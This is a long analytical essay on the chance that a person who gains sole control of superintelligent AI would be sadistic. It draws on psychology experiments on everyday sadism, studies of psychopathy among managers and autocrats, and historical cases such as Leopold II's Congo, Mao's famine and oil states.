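The skeptics' estimates are not especially low. Habryka puts the chance that Putin actively wants torture, as opposed to hating particular people, at about 3%. He also says his arguments make him more than 90% confident about Putin, even if some people would like to have others around to terrorize. He gave both figures in quick replies to readers, and both concern only Putin. The chance could be higher for whoever seized the world, if the attempt attracts sadists.

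The other skeptic sees a 90% to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person gains and keeps control of superintelligent AI. This writer puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain that control, but admits to being very uncertain. The top of that range equals the 10% that a more worried commenter gave for a supreme ruler with more sadism than empathy. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but people on opposite sides of the dispute evidently don't always disagree much about how dangerous such a ruler would be.

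If we use Habryka's 3% instead of that 10% in the earlier rough calculation and keep the invented one-in-five chances for the other steps, the risk falls from about 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 4,200. The invented numbers affect the answer far more than the disagreement about sadism does.

The skeptics also make large concessions. Habryka says he wrote his essay quickly and has no confident model of whose values would turn out well after reflection. His argument assumes that the ruler has a capable AI that prevents stupid mistakes, and he thinks most worlds in which Putin gained that much power would be "much dumber". The other writer agrees that a truly sadistic ruler would be a catastrophe and considers the question far too uncertain to bet the future on. Habryka would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI for a long while, so that nobody ends up in this position.

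## How rare sadism is and whether the climb to power selects for it

The skeptics' claim that sadism is rare among elites depends on how common sadists are in the general population and how much better or worse they do than other people in the competition for power.

Researchers know much more about the general population than about rulers, because rulers don't volunteer for experiments.

### What people admit to

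The simplest way to measure sadism is with a questionnaire. The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale has ten statements, such as "Hurting people is exciting". Another questionnaire includes "I enjoy hurting people", along with milder items about liking realistic blood in video games. Researchers usually compare higher scorers with lower scorers, so a "sadist" in these studies is often just a student who agreed with such statements more than other students did.

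The researchers who proposed the dark factor, the common core of the dark traits, published the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item questionnaire. About 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked got two.

Agreeing with either statement seems to be a better sign of a grudge than of sadism. Someone who agrees may well be thinking of a violent former husband or a man who hurt their child. Only about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at least some of those who wanted others to suffer didn't claim to be comfortable causing it. Neither statement measures how many people the respondent would like to see suffer, which is what matters for an s-risk.

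Surveys are also bad at measuring rare traits. Suppose that 1% of people are sadistic and admit it, and that another 4% answer at random. If two of the five possible answers count as agreement, the random answers add 1.6 percentage points, which brings the survey's estimate to 2.6%, more than twice the true rate. But real sadists have good reasons to lie, which pushes the estimate down, and nobody knows which error is larger.

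In *Evil*, Baumeister looks at people who had been violent and concludes that only a small minority of them enjoy it. This somewhat supports the skeptic's case, but most violent people are in some danger themselves, and a few of them might enjoy violence if they were perfectly safe.

### Killing bugs and blasting strangers

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether people who score high on these questionnaires would act cruelly. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. Three live pill bugs sat beside it in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away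 from the blades.

About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs and another 27% chose to help kill them. Choosing one of these jobs is weak evidence of sadism, because many people would rather kill an insect than clean a toilet. But students with higher sadism scores were more likely to choose killing, and each additional standard deviation on the scale roughly doubled the odds. High scorers who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who had picked another job. The link between sadism and job choice was fragile, losing statistical significance without controls for gender and fear of bugs.

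In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent they thought was a student in another room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent never did. When blasting took no extra work, sadism and psychopathy both predicted harsher blasts. But 39 of the students had to earn each blast by counting letters in paragraphs of nonsense text, and among them only sadism predicted who would do that work.

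The claim that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person rests largely on this result, which was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value was 0.08, and it rose to 0.14 when the researchers left gender out of the analysis.

Buckels and colleagues didn't count sadists, though they write of the "surprising commonness" of everyday sadism. They found that students who scored higher on sadism than their classmates behaved somewhat more cruelly, which could be true even if none of the students was very cruel. They also admit that enjoying the death of a bug may not extend to enjoying harm to people. Wanting a planet full of prisoners is far more extreme than the behavior they studied.

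### Destroying other people's money

Economists have a test that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, paid 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands to evaluate magazine advertisements. Each student had an anonymous partner, and after every round each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings. Doing so cost them nothing and gained them nothing.

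In one version, the partner could see exactly what had happened, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of their decisions. In the other, chance also destroyed a random amount, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was to blame, and the rate rose to 39.4%. Students with low earnings were no more destructive than the rest, so envy doesn't seem to explain the destruction.

Some people destroy another person's money even when they have to pay to do it. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Herrmann charged people for destroying their partner's money in a game that each pair played only once. Jeon and Mago's review of these games, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026), reports that 25.8% of people destroyed money when the loss could be blamed on chance, and 10% did when it couldn't.

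Fear is another possible motive, since a player who expects to lose money may want to get even in advance. Of the players who destroyed money, 56% in Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version and 86% in the open version expected the other player to do the same to them.

A secure ruler of the world would have nobody to fear, so the games most like his situation are those in which only one player can do damage. The results vary a lot. In one game that Jeon and Mago describe, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The rate of destruction was 77.8% when either player could strike, but nobody struck when only one could. In a simpler version of that game, 4% of people struck when they faced no threat. Two other teams gave one player the power to destroy the other's money. One found a rate of 11% in an online study of more than 400 Americans, in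 which destruction was free, and the other found a rate of 15.5%.

Fear explains much of what looks like nastiness, and a secure ruler wouldn't have that reason to harm people. But he also wouldn't have to answer to anyone, and the fear of being seen restrains people in experimental games. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), which combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants, found that people destroyed other players' earnings less often when others could observe them. On average, they did so in about 30% of cases, across both long feuds and single games between strangers.

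People can behave worse in groups. Jeon and Mago report experiments with more than 10,000 people in which the rate of destruction rose from about 4% when people decided alone to about 13% when they decided in a group and nobody had to take personal responsibility. This matters if a small group takes over the world, since each member could blame the others.

### Whether more harm brings more pleasure

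Even a person who destroys money purely for pleasure may not want to destroy a lot of it. Jeon and Mago separate the possible motives in a formula for how satisfied a player is with the result:

U = (E − c·d − δ′·d′) + s + α·d + β(δ·d) + r(d′)·d

Here d is 1 if the player destroys the other's money and 0 otherwise, and d′ is the same for the other player. The part in brackets is the money the player ends up with, which is the starting amount E minus the cost c of destroying and any loss δ′ the other player inflicts. The term s covers feelings about who has more, and r covers the wish to retaliate for harm that the player has suffered or expects.

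The other two terms, α and β, describe the pleasure of hurting someone. α is a fixed pleasure from doing any damage, however small. β depends on the damage δ, so a bigger loss can be more enjoyable than a small one. A ruler with a large α and no β might be content with one victim, and only a ruler whose β kept growing with the damage would want trillions.

Abbink and Sadrieh's students could choose how much to destroy, so their choices give a hint about β. In the hidden version, they destroyed something in 39.4% of decisions, and 20.4% of the maximum overall. When they destroyed anything, they destroyed about half of what they could on average (20.4 ÷ 39.4 ≈ 52%), even though destroying the rest would have cost them nothing. Some may have stopped at half to avoid being caught, because very large losses would have given the culprit away, so this restraint supports the skeptics less than it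 first appears to. The stakes were also less than a euro, and many people who would take 40 cents from a stranger as a joke would be appalled to cause the stranger real pain.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

Most people are much kinder when the harm is physical. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

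Other researchers have found the same pattern, but it is less general than it first seemed. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* replicates it but also reports an opposite, selfish bias, in which people are less willing to take shocks for somebody else's profit than for their own. In the experiments behind *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, the extra concern for strangers effectively disappeared when people had to choose between shocks and losing money, rather than shocks and gaining less. Crockett's participants could also give some of their winnings to charity at the end, and they gave only about 20% on average, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

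An online version with imaginary shocks shows that this kindness can be limited. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks, and in 37% when they would get them themselves. They were kinder to the stranger than to themselves, but in more than half of the trials involving the stranger, they still chose more money and more shocks.

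Some people in these experiments accepted the stranger's suffering to get money, but nobody had to want him to suffer. This fits the skeptics' view that people mostly hurt others for some further reason. However, averages are a poor guide to the few people at the extreme. If 99 people in a hundred would pay to spare a stranger and one would pay to hurt him, people would still look kind on average, but the risk of sadistic rule comes from that one person.

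### Managers and politicians

Most research on powerful people measures psychopathy rather than sadism, and most of its subjects aren't very powerful. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), the best-known study, used interviews and performance records to examine 203 professionals whose companies had picked them for management development programmes. Nearly 4% were at the threshold for psychopathy, compared with 0.2% of the general population (Green Left, *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study*, 2011).

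That makes psychopaths look about twenty times as common in management, but 4% of 203 is only about eight people, so the true share could easily be 2% or 7%. The managers' average score was lower than the public's, though a few managers had very high scores.

The 0.2% matters even more, because a 2021 review of general-population studies by Sanz-García and colleagues found 1.2% with the checklist Babiak used, which would cut the ratio to about three. Across all types of test, the review found 4.5% for the general population and 12.9% for samples from certain professions, including managers, which is also a ratio of about three. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls the evidence for higher rates of psychopathy in business tentative and notes that a commonly cited comparison of 3% with 1% comes from a single study.

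Landay, Harms and Credé pooled the research on psychopathy and leadership in 2019 and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Such weak relationships are a reason to doubt that psychopaths dominate boardrooms. But a small advantage can compound over a career. Someone who is 1.5 times as likely as a rival to win each of five promotions is 7.6 times as likely to win all five.

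There is less research on politicians. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a six-item questionnaire on the dark factor to candidates for German state parliaments. The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on its five-point scale than German students, a large difference. They were candidates in a democracy, though, and many presumably lost.

Nai and Toros (2020) gathered more relevant evidence by asking experts to rate the personalities of political leaders. The experts rated autocrats less agreeable than other leaders and higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

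Ratings like these can show what informed people think of a leader, based on his speeches, his decisions and how he treats rivals in public. When several experts agree, they are probably responding to something real. But they already know which leaders are autocrats. Almost anyone would call a man who jails journalists callous, so a high callousness rating may reflect only that he jails them. The experts also can't see what a leader enjoys in private, so they could give a sadist and a cold strategist the same ratings if both had ordered the same arrests.

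None of these studies of powerful people measured sadism separately. But Buckels and colleagues found a moderate correlation between sadism and psychopathy, so a contest that favours psychopaths will also favour sadists somewhat.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose psychopaths are ten times as likely as other people to win power, and sadism by itself makes no difference. Suppose also that 30% of sadists are psychopaths but only 2% of other people are. The average sadist then has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 times a non-psychopath's chance of winning power, and the average non-sadist has 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18 times that chance. Sadists are therefore about three times as likely as non-sadists to win power, compared with ten times for psychopaths relative to non-psychopaths.

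### From the population to the winner

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let b be the share of sadists in the population, called the base rate, and let k be how many times as likely a sadist is as anyone else to win supreme power. If an ordinary person's chance is p, a sadist's is kp. Sadists then contribute kbp to the expected number of winners and everyone else contributes (1 − b)p. The p cancels, and the share of sadists among winners is:

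kb / (kb + 1 − b)

If k is 1, sadists are as common among winners as in the population. If k is below 1, the climb selects against them. The table gives the chance that the winner is a sadist for different values of b and k.

| Base rate (b) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 11 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 4.8% | 10% | 23% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5% | 21% | 37% | 61% |

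The commenter who guessed that 1% of people, but 10% of supreme rulers, would have more sadism than empathy was implicitly assuming a k of 11. With the same 1% base rate, Habryka's 3% chance that Putin actively wants torture implies a k of about 3. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but different views about k could explain much of the disagreement.

The base rate, b, depends on which desires count as sadism. If b includes everyone who would like some particular enemy to suffer, 5% is probably too low, given the 17% in the survey. If it includes only people who would enjoy hurting strangers for no reason, 1% is a reasonable guess, though no study has measured it well. If it includes only those who would want ever more victims, even 0.1% might be too high. With a b of 0.1%, a k of 30 gives a chance of only 2.9%.

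Someone could easily make the mistake of multiplying a high base rate from a survey about grudges by a high selection factor k from a study of psychopathic managers, then treating the result as the chance of a ruler who wants mass suffering. Each number might be accurate for what it measured, but people who hold grudges, psychopathic managers and rulers who want mass suffering are three different kinds of people.

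The formula also uses a single value for k, but k probably depends on the route to power. Dark traits may help more in chaotic times or in a revolution than in an ordinary election. Someone who expects the world's first AI-empowered ruler to emerge from a violent struggle should therefore use a higher k than someone who expects him to come from the management of a technology company.

### Whether cruelty helps a career

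A simple argument for a high k is that anyone climbing to the top will often have to choose between hurting someone and giving up a chance at more power. Kind people will sometimes give up the chance, so crueller people will get ahead of them.

In an online discussion of this argument, a critic objected that it confuses being willing to hurt people with wanting to. Baseball players have to run, the critic said, but people who love running aren't necessarily the best players. They might spend too much time running and too little practising hitting, or take up athletics instead. Similarly, a politician who has to destroy a rival may do it better if he takes no particular pleasure in it and stops when the rival is no longer a threat.

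This is a strong objection. It means the ruthlessness of successful dictators is much weaker evidence for sadism than it looks. Habryka's argument about competence also depends on whether a taste for cruelty helps or hinders an ambitious person.

One reply is that a sadist should be willing to work harder to win a job, because he would enjoy his rival's defeat as well as getting the job. The critic answered that this extra effort may be a mistake, because a political career consists of many contests, and someone who puts too much effort into humiliating one opponent will have less left for the next.

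Wanting others to lose also makes it harder to cooperate. Suppose two officials each get 3 points if they help each other and 1 point if they betray each other. A selfish official has a reason to keep cooperating, since he prefers 3 points to 1. But an official who dislikes the other's gain as much as he likes his own values mutual help at 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual betrayal at 1 − 1 = 0. He loses nothing if cooperation ends, so threatening to end it can't keep him loyal.

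Such a person would also bargain badly. He would refuse an offer of 4 points out of 10 even if refusing left both sides with nothing, because 4 − 6 is less than zero. A politician who turned down every deal that gave the other side more than half would get a reputation for spite and soon run out of partners.

These arguments are convincing when applied to someone who wants everybody to lose, but many sadists may not be like that. A man could be a reliable ally to his equals and keep his cruelty for prisoners and servants. In the noise experiment, the students with high sadism scores were the ones who made their blasts stronger after learning that the opponent wouldn't fight back. If sadists prefer helpless victims, they may be careful around anyone who could hurt their careers.

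In the study by Babiak and colleagues, psychopathic managers got bad reviews from their subordinates and were poor at working in teams, but they communicated well and sometimes got high marks from their superiors. If superiors decide who gets promoted, it may not matter much that subordinates can see what a person is like.

People also get a bad reputation only if others find out what they did. The students in Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment destroyed money more than four times as often when they could hide it, so people who look decent in public may behave quite differently when nobody can see them. A party committee choosing a leader mostly sees how he behaves when he knows people are watching.

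The critic did accept one reason to expect more sadists in power, which is that they may be more likely to seek it. A person who enjoys dominating others has an obvious reason to want a job that allows it, and might join the secret police or run for office when someone equally talented would choose another career. This could raise k even if sadism gave no advantage in the contest for power. For example, if sadists are six times as likely as other people to try for power but only half as likely to succeed when they try, k is 6 × 0.5 = 3.

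There is a little evidence that the climb to power selects for sadism. In a 2019 study, all four dark traits, including sadism, were associated with a stronger desire for power, but the link was strongest for narcissism and psychopathy. Sadists may want power mostly because many of them are also narcissists or psychopaths.

Sadists are probably more likely than other people to win power, because they have an extra reason to seek it and because sadism tends to come with other traits that help people get it. But the claim that they are 30 times as likely seems hard to justify. Sadism would have to be a bigger advantage than psychopathy appears to be in even the most dramatic study of managers, although spite loses people allies and deals. If 1% of people are sadists and they are between 1 and 10 times as likely as others to win power, the chance that the winner enjoys other people's suffering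 is between 1% and about 9%. The chance that he wants it without limit is much smaller. But all the evidence about how much sadism helps comes from careers in which people needed colleagues. Someone who took power mainly with the help of machines would need fewer of them, so being known as cruel would do less to stop him.

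## Whether rulers were cruel by need or by taste

Skeptics think most of the suffering under bad rulers came from extraction, conquest, fear of rebellion or mistakes. If so, a ruler with unlimited AI labour and an excellent AI adviser would have no reason for most of the cruelty seen in history. The skeptic who thinks powerful people are only slightly worse than average claims that every historical example they know of fits this pattern.

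A ruler could profit from a massacre and enjoy it too, so evidence that he gained from cruelty doesn't rule out a taste for it. The most useful cases are those in which the profits changed or the cruelty cost the ruler money.

### Leopold's two countries

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, and he also personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the same man ruled both countries at once. Leopold supported an 1889 law that banned work for children under twelve in Belgium, but his soldiers in the Congo cut off children's hands.

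The rubber trade explains a lot of the violence. *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero, 2017) describes how the trade worked. The pneumatic tyre created a huge demand for rubber after 1890, and Leopold gave two companies, in which he held a majority stake, the sole right to collect it in two large river basins. Every man there had to deliver about four kilos of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one district took ten days out of fourteen. The companies' European agents earned more when they collected more rubber. Guards whipped or killed villagers who fell short and held their families for ransom. The guards also had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used, to show they hadn't wasted any.

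A kilo of Congo rubber cost the companies about 1.35 francs to obtain and ship to Antwerp, and by 1898 it sold for more than 10 francs. By 1905 the wild rubber had nearly run out, and both companies left the next year. Growing outrage in Europe also helped drive them out, but the violence rose and fell with the rubber boom, roughly as skeptics would predict. An often-repeated estimate is that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and many of the victims died of hunger or sleeping sickness.

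The participant in the online debate who brought up Leopold blames the difference in power instead, pointing out that Belgian miners also produced something valuable and nobody cut off their hands. Bueno de Mesquita largely agrees. He argues that Leopold needed broad support to govern Belgium but only a few hired men to govern the Congo, and that the Congo shows the real Leopold because he could rule it however he liked. To test whether racism explains why Leopold treated the Congolese worse, Bueno de Mesquita looks at Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who took over the same country in 1965 and also robbed and tortured his subjects.

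Both explanations seem right, since Leopold needed both the motive and the power. Lowes and Montero compare villages just inside the two concessions with villages just outside them. Leopold ruled all of these villages, and nobody in them had any say in what he did. But outside the concessions, traders had no monopoly and no state soldiers to collect rubber for them. People from inside the old boundaries are still poorer, less educated and less healthy than those from just outside, which suggests that the rubber system did a great deal of harm beyond that of living under an absolute ruler.

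There is little sign that Leopold enjoyed the suffering. He never visited the Congo, and a man who liked watching people in pain would presumably have gone. Some of his officers may have enjoyed it. Captain Léon Rom reportedly edged his flower bed with more than twenty human heads. He may have meant them as a warning, but the display looks a lot like enjoyment.

A ruler who depends on human enforcers gives jobs to people like Rom, whatever his own tastes. Obedient machines wouldn't add any cruelty of their own, so an AI-empowered ruler would have to ask for sadism to get it, which supports the skeptics' case.

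### Serf owners

Until 1861, Russian nobles could flog their serfs, sell them and force them to work. Most owners wanted labour or cash rents. The skeptic just mentioned describes the owners as selfish but seldom sadistic, and thinks some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing financial ruin. The skeptic admits to knowing the period only from asking AI systems about it, so this description is weak evidence. Still, historians generally agree that serfdom was mainly a way of living off other people's work.

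Serf owners are a useful test because many of them inherited their power. They didn't have to beat thousands of rivals for it, so they weren't selected for ruthlessness. About 100,000 nobles owned serfs in the last years of the system, and most could do almost anything to their serfs short of murder.

Darya Saltykova, a widow with an estate near Moscow, beat servants to death, often for supposedly washing the floors or the laundry badly. Officials ignored or suppressed repeated complaints until two of her serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great in 1762. In 1768 a court found her guilty of killing 38 people, and she spent the rest of her life locked up in a convent. Her killings can't have been a way to make money, because her serfs were valuable property.

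Her case became a scandal, which suggests that killing on this scale was unusual. But it is hard to tell how rare milder sadism was, because a decree of 1767 forbade serfs to complain to the monarch about their owners, and an owner who enjoyed flogging people could call it discipline.

Saltykova's case also exposes a weakness in the argument from abundance. Unlimited wealth would remove the need for cruelty and let rulers be kind with very little sacrifice, but rulers who enjoy cruelty could indulge it just as easily. Saltykova lost a worker every time she killed one, while an AI-empowered ruler with her tastes would lose nothing.

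### The Great Leap famine

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. His officials forced peasants into communes and took millions of them off the land to make steel. The famine that followed was the deadliest in history. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimates in *Tombstone* that 36 million people died. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates 45 million or more in *Mao's Great Famine*, and some other estimates are less than half of Dikötter's.

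Much of the famine under Mao began as error. Local officials competed to report miraculous harvests, and the state then took its share of the grain based on those false figures. Bueno de Mesquita counts Mao among the few autocrats who seem to have wanted to help the poor but had terrible ideas about how to do it. The Soviet Union had a smaller disaster of the same kind when a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The party chief slaughtered so many animals to keep his promise that he crippled production for years, and he ended up killing himself. A ruler with an honest and very capable AI would be much less likely to believe such promises.

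But ignorance only partly excuses Mao. In the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap at a party meeting, and Mao purged him, which made officials even more afraid to report hunger. Good information doesn't help much if the ruler punishes people for giving it to him. China also exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year. If 200 kilos of grain can keep a person alive for a year, those exports would have fed around 20 million people.

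Historians disagree about how many of the famine deaths Mao knowingly accepted. Dikötter quotes him telling a meeting in 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics reply that Mao was talking about cancelling half of the country's industrial projects and used starving people as a metaphor. Yang puts more of the blame on a system in which every official had to please the one above him. On any of these accounts, Mao was callous on an enormous scale but not sadistic, because he cared far more about his programme than about the people it was starving.

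Dikötter estimates that at least 2.5 million of the victims died from beatings, torture or summary killing. Yang describes officials in the district of Xinyang torturing peasants to make them give up grain that they didn't have. Much of this violence resembles that in the Congo, where frightened men also used terror to meet quotas. Some of the torturers probably enjoyed it, but nobody knows how many.

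The skeptic also claims that under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. Dikötter's figures for China's Great Leap Forward support this, with about 42.5 million deaths from hunger, disease and other causes and 2.5 million from violence, a ratio of 17 to 1. But China isn't representative of all dictatorships. Stalin's famine of the early 1930s killed perhaps 7 million people, while his executions and labour camps killed well over 2 million, so the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. The Nazis deliberately murdered about 6 million Jews. Executions may account for about half of the deaths under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.

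The claim also groups together deaths that should be counted separately. A famine that a ruler could have stopped is more than bad management, and a general who kills civilians to win a war may feel no malice towards them. The skeptic is probably right that malice accounts for far less than a tenth of the deaths if it means sadism by the ruler himself. But ten to one is too optimistic as an estimate of how many deaths better information would have prevented.

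### Killing to win wars

Political scientists have found that governments often commit massacres for military reasons. In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000. Governments were much more likely to commit mass killings when fighting guerrillas than in other wars. The risk was higher still if the guerrillas had strong support from local civilians or posed a serious threat to the government.

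Guerrillas get food, shelter and information from civilians, and villages are easier to find than guerrillas. A passage by Valentino in Political Violence at a Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012) cites Mao's comparison of the guerrilla to a fish and the people to the sea. A government that can't catch the guerrillas may try to kill or drive out the civilians they depend on.

This is good evidence for the skeptics. If governments killed mainly because their leaders enjoyed it, the killing probably wouldn't depend on how much help the enemy got from villagers. Killing civilians also seems to work some of the time. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines how Britain defeated the Boers in South Africa between 1899 and 1902. The British burned farms and put civilians in camps, where nearly 28,000 Boers died, most of them children, along with many thousands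 of black Africans. A ruler whose machines could find every guerrilla wouldn't need to do this, and probably wouldn't face a guerrilla war at all.

The study has two limits as evidence about rulers in general. It begins in 1945, after most of the colonial conquests. *Civilized Barbarism* attributes 25 to 30 million deaths to colonial violence, 95% of them civilian, and criticizes most research on harm to civilians for leaving out colonial wars. The study also covers only wars, and some of the worst killing wasn't needed to win a war.

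Valentino's own theory of mass killing is broader. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, quotes him as calling it a brutal strategy to achieve "leaders' most important ideological objectives" as well as to counter threats. Abundance and safety would remove the threats but not the ideology. The Nazis went on murdering Jewish workers while their own arms factories were short of labour, which made it harder for them to win the war. Killing can therefore be strategic and still appeal to a leader who is rich and safe, if his goal is ideological, such as a world without Jews.

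### When machines replace forced workers

Forced labour is the kind of cruelty that AI seems most likely to make pointless. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models when employers use force, which helps to show what effect cheap machines would have on forced labour.

An employer chooses an amount of coercion, *g*, which covers guards, threats and anything else that makes refusing the job worse for a worker. He then promises a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The worker chooses how hard to try, and his effort *a* is the probability that he succeeds. If he refuses the job, he gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is what he could have earned elsewhere.

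Each extra unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage with probability *a*, so he saves *a* on average. The coercion costs him *ηχ*(*g*), where *χ* gets steeper as *g* rises and *η* is higher if force is expensive or illegal. He adds coercion until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

χ′(g) = a/η

Employers who want more effort use more force. The effort they want rises with *Px* − *ū*, where *Px* is the value of a successful worker's output (price times quantity) and *ū* is the value of his outside option. A larger gap therefore leads to more effort and more coercion.

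Machines lower both sides of this gap. They lower *Px* because they can make the same goods cheaply, but they also lower *ū* because they take the other jobs a worker could have run away to. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen.

| Stage | Value of output (*Px*) | Alternative (*ū*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines take most other jobs | 9 | 1 | 8 |
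| Machines do nearly everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Coercion gets worse in the second stage and then eases. Once the gap is smaller than the cost of getting any effort from the worker, forcing him to work is no longer profitable. So the skeptics are probably right about a world with full automation, but partial automation could make forced labour worse on the way there.

The Black Death instead made workers scarce, and its effects were also mixed. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) describes how serfdom grew harsher in eastern Europe after the plague but declined in the west, where a similar share of people had died. Acemoglu and Wolitzky attribute the difference to western serfs having better alternatives, especially in the towns. Employers can also deliberately make the alternatives worse. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, study the British Caribbean after slavery,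 where plantation owners could lobby to have small farmers evicted and jailed so that more people would have to work on the plantations.

The model's prediction is much worse for digital workers, if they can suffer. Such a worker may be valuable, has nowhere to run to (so *ū* is tiny) and costs almost nothing to threaten (so *η* is tiny), and under these conditions the model predicts extreme coercion. But an employer who can design a mind from scratch could make it want to work, and then he wouldn't have to threaten it.

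Acemoglu and Wolitzky study what happens to workers while somebody wants their labour. When nobody wants it, the worker in their model goes free and gets *ū*. In the last row of the table, *ū* is zero, so the worker is freed but starves.

### Rulers who live on oil

Oil states give some idea of how rulers behave when they don't need their subjects' work. Oil brings in a lot of money with few workers, many of them foreign, so a government can get rich without the labor of most of its people. This is probably the closest available comparison to rulers with advanced AI, but it is imperfect because the rulers of oil states still have rivals and grow old.

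The skeptical premise implies that such rulers have fewer reasons to kill. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) predict nearly the reverse. In their model, mass killing is most likely where a country earns a lot from natural resources, is divided into hostile groups, has rules that limit how unequally the groups can share the money, and has workers who produce little. Their data on countries and ethnic groups support the prediction about natural resources for oil, gas and diamonds.

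Suppose oil brings in 1,000 a year, which the law divides equally among 100 people, so each gets 10. If a member of the weaker group adds only 2 to the stronger group's income by working, killing him frees up 10 and costs 2. If he adds 50, killing him still frees up 10 but costs 50. Labour protects people when it is worth more to the stronger group than their share of the oil income, and abundance removes that protection.

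A ruler has this motive only if he has to share. One with complete control wouldn't owe anyone a share, so he wouldn't need to kill people to avoid giving them one. The danger is greater if several people or countries control advanced AI and have to divide the proceeds, or while one of them is still trying to take everything.

Equatorial Guinea's government got rich while most of its people stayed poor. Teodoro Obiang has ruled the country since 1979, and oil companies made large discoveries there in the 1990s. By about 2008, national income had reached around $20,000 a head, among the highest in Africa. Yet a household survey in 2006 put about three quarters of the population below the national poverty line. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that, in the years with available figures, the government had spent about 80% of its budget on construction projects and only 2% to 3% on health and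 education. The president's son bought a mansion in Malibu for about $30 million. As the oil has declined, income has fallen to roughly $7,000 a head.

Former prisoners and human rights groups have described torture in Equatorial Guinea's jails, mostly of opponents and suspected plotters. But poverty in the country, such as a family's lack of clean water, comes mostly from government neglect rather than sadism. Obiang's uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema, ruled before the oil and was much more murderous. He killed tens of thousands of people and drove perhaps a third of the population out of the country. This terror ended when Obiang overthrew him, well over a decade before the oil money arrived, so the skeptics cannot credit oil with ending it.

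Qatar has an income of around $80,000 per resident and gives its citizens free healthcare, free education and often a comfortable government job. But citizens are only about a tenth of the population. Migrants do nearly all the work in private companies, and for decades they couldn't change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission. Qatar ended most of these rules by 2020, but human rights groups still report unpaid wages and employers who punish workers for leaving. The International Labour Organization counted 50 deaths and about 500 severe injuries at work in 2020.

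The emir may be fond of his citizens, but he also has political reasons to keep them happy. Even rich states can withdraw their generosity. Kuwait, which treats its citizens about as well, has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024.

The abuse of migrant workers in Qatar fits the skeptical account well, since employers exploit them for cheap labour. Robots could end the abuse, but the migrants would lose their jobs, and Gulf builders would have no reason to keep paying them. That would hurt Nepal, where money sent home by workers abroad makes up about a quarter of the economy.

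### People nobody needs

Both sides of the online debate mention Native Americans. The skeptic says that settlers killed them for their land, and that a ruler with whole galaxies to use wouldn't need anyone's land. The other participant points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and that this did nothing to protect them. A ruler who wanted Earth for some project of his own could treat its inhabitants the same way, without hating them or wanting them to suffer.

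Skeptics can again reply that a trace of kindness would be enough. If a ruler had a billion times the wealth the world produces today and gave away one millionth of it, people would receive a thousand times today's output. Nearly everyone cares enough about others to give up a millionth of a fortune that size.

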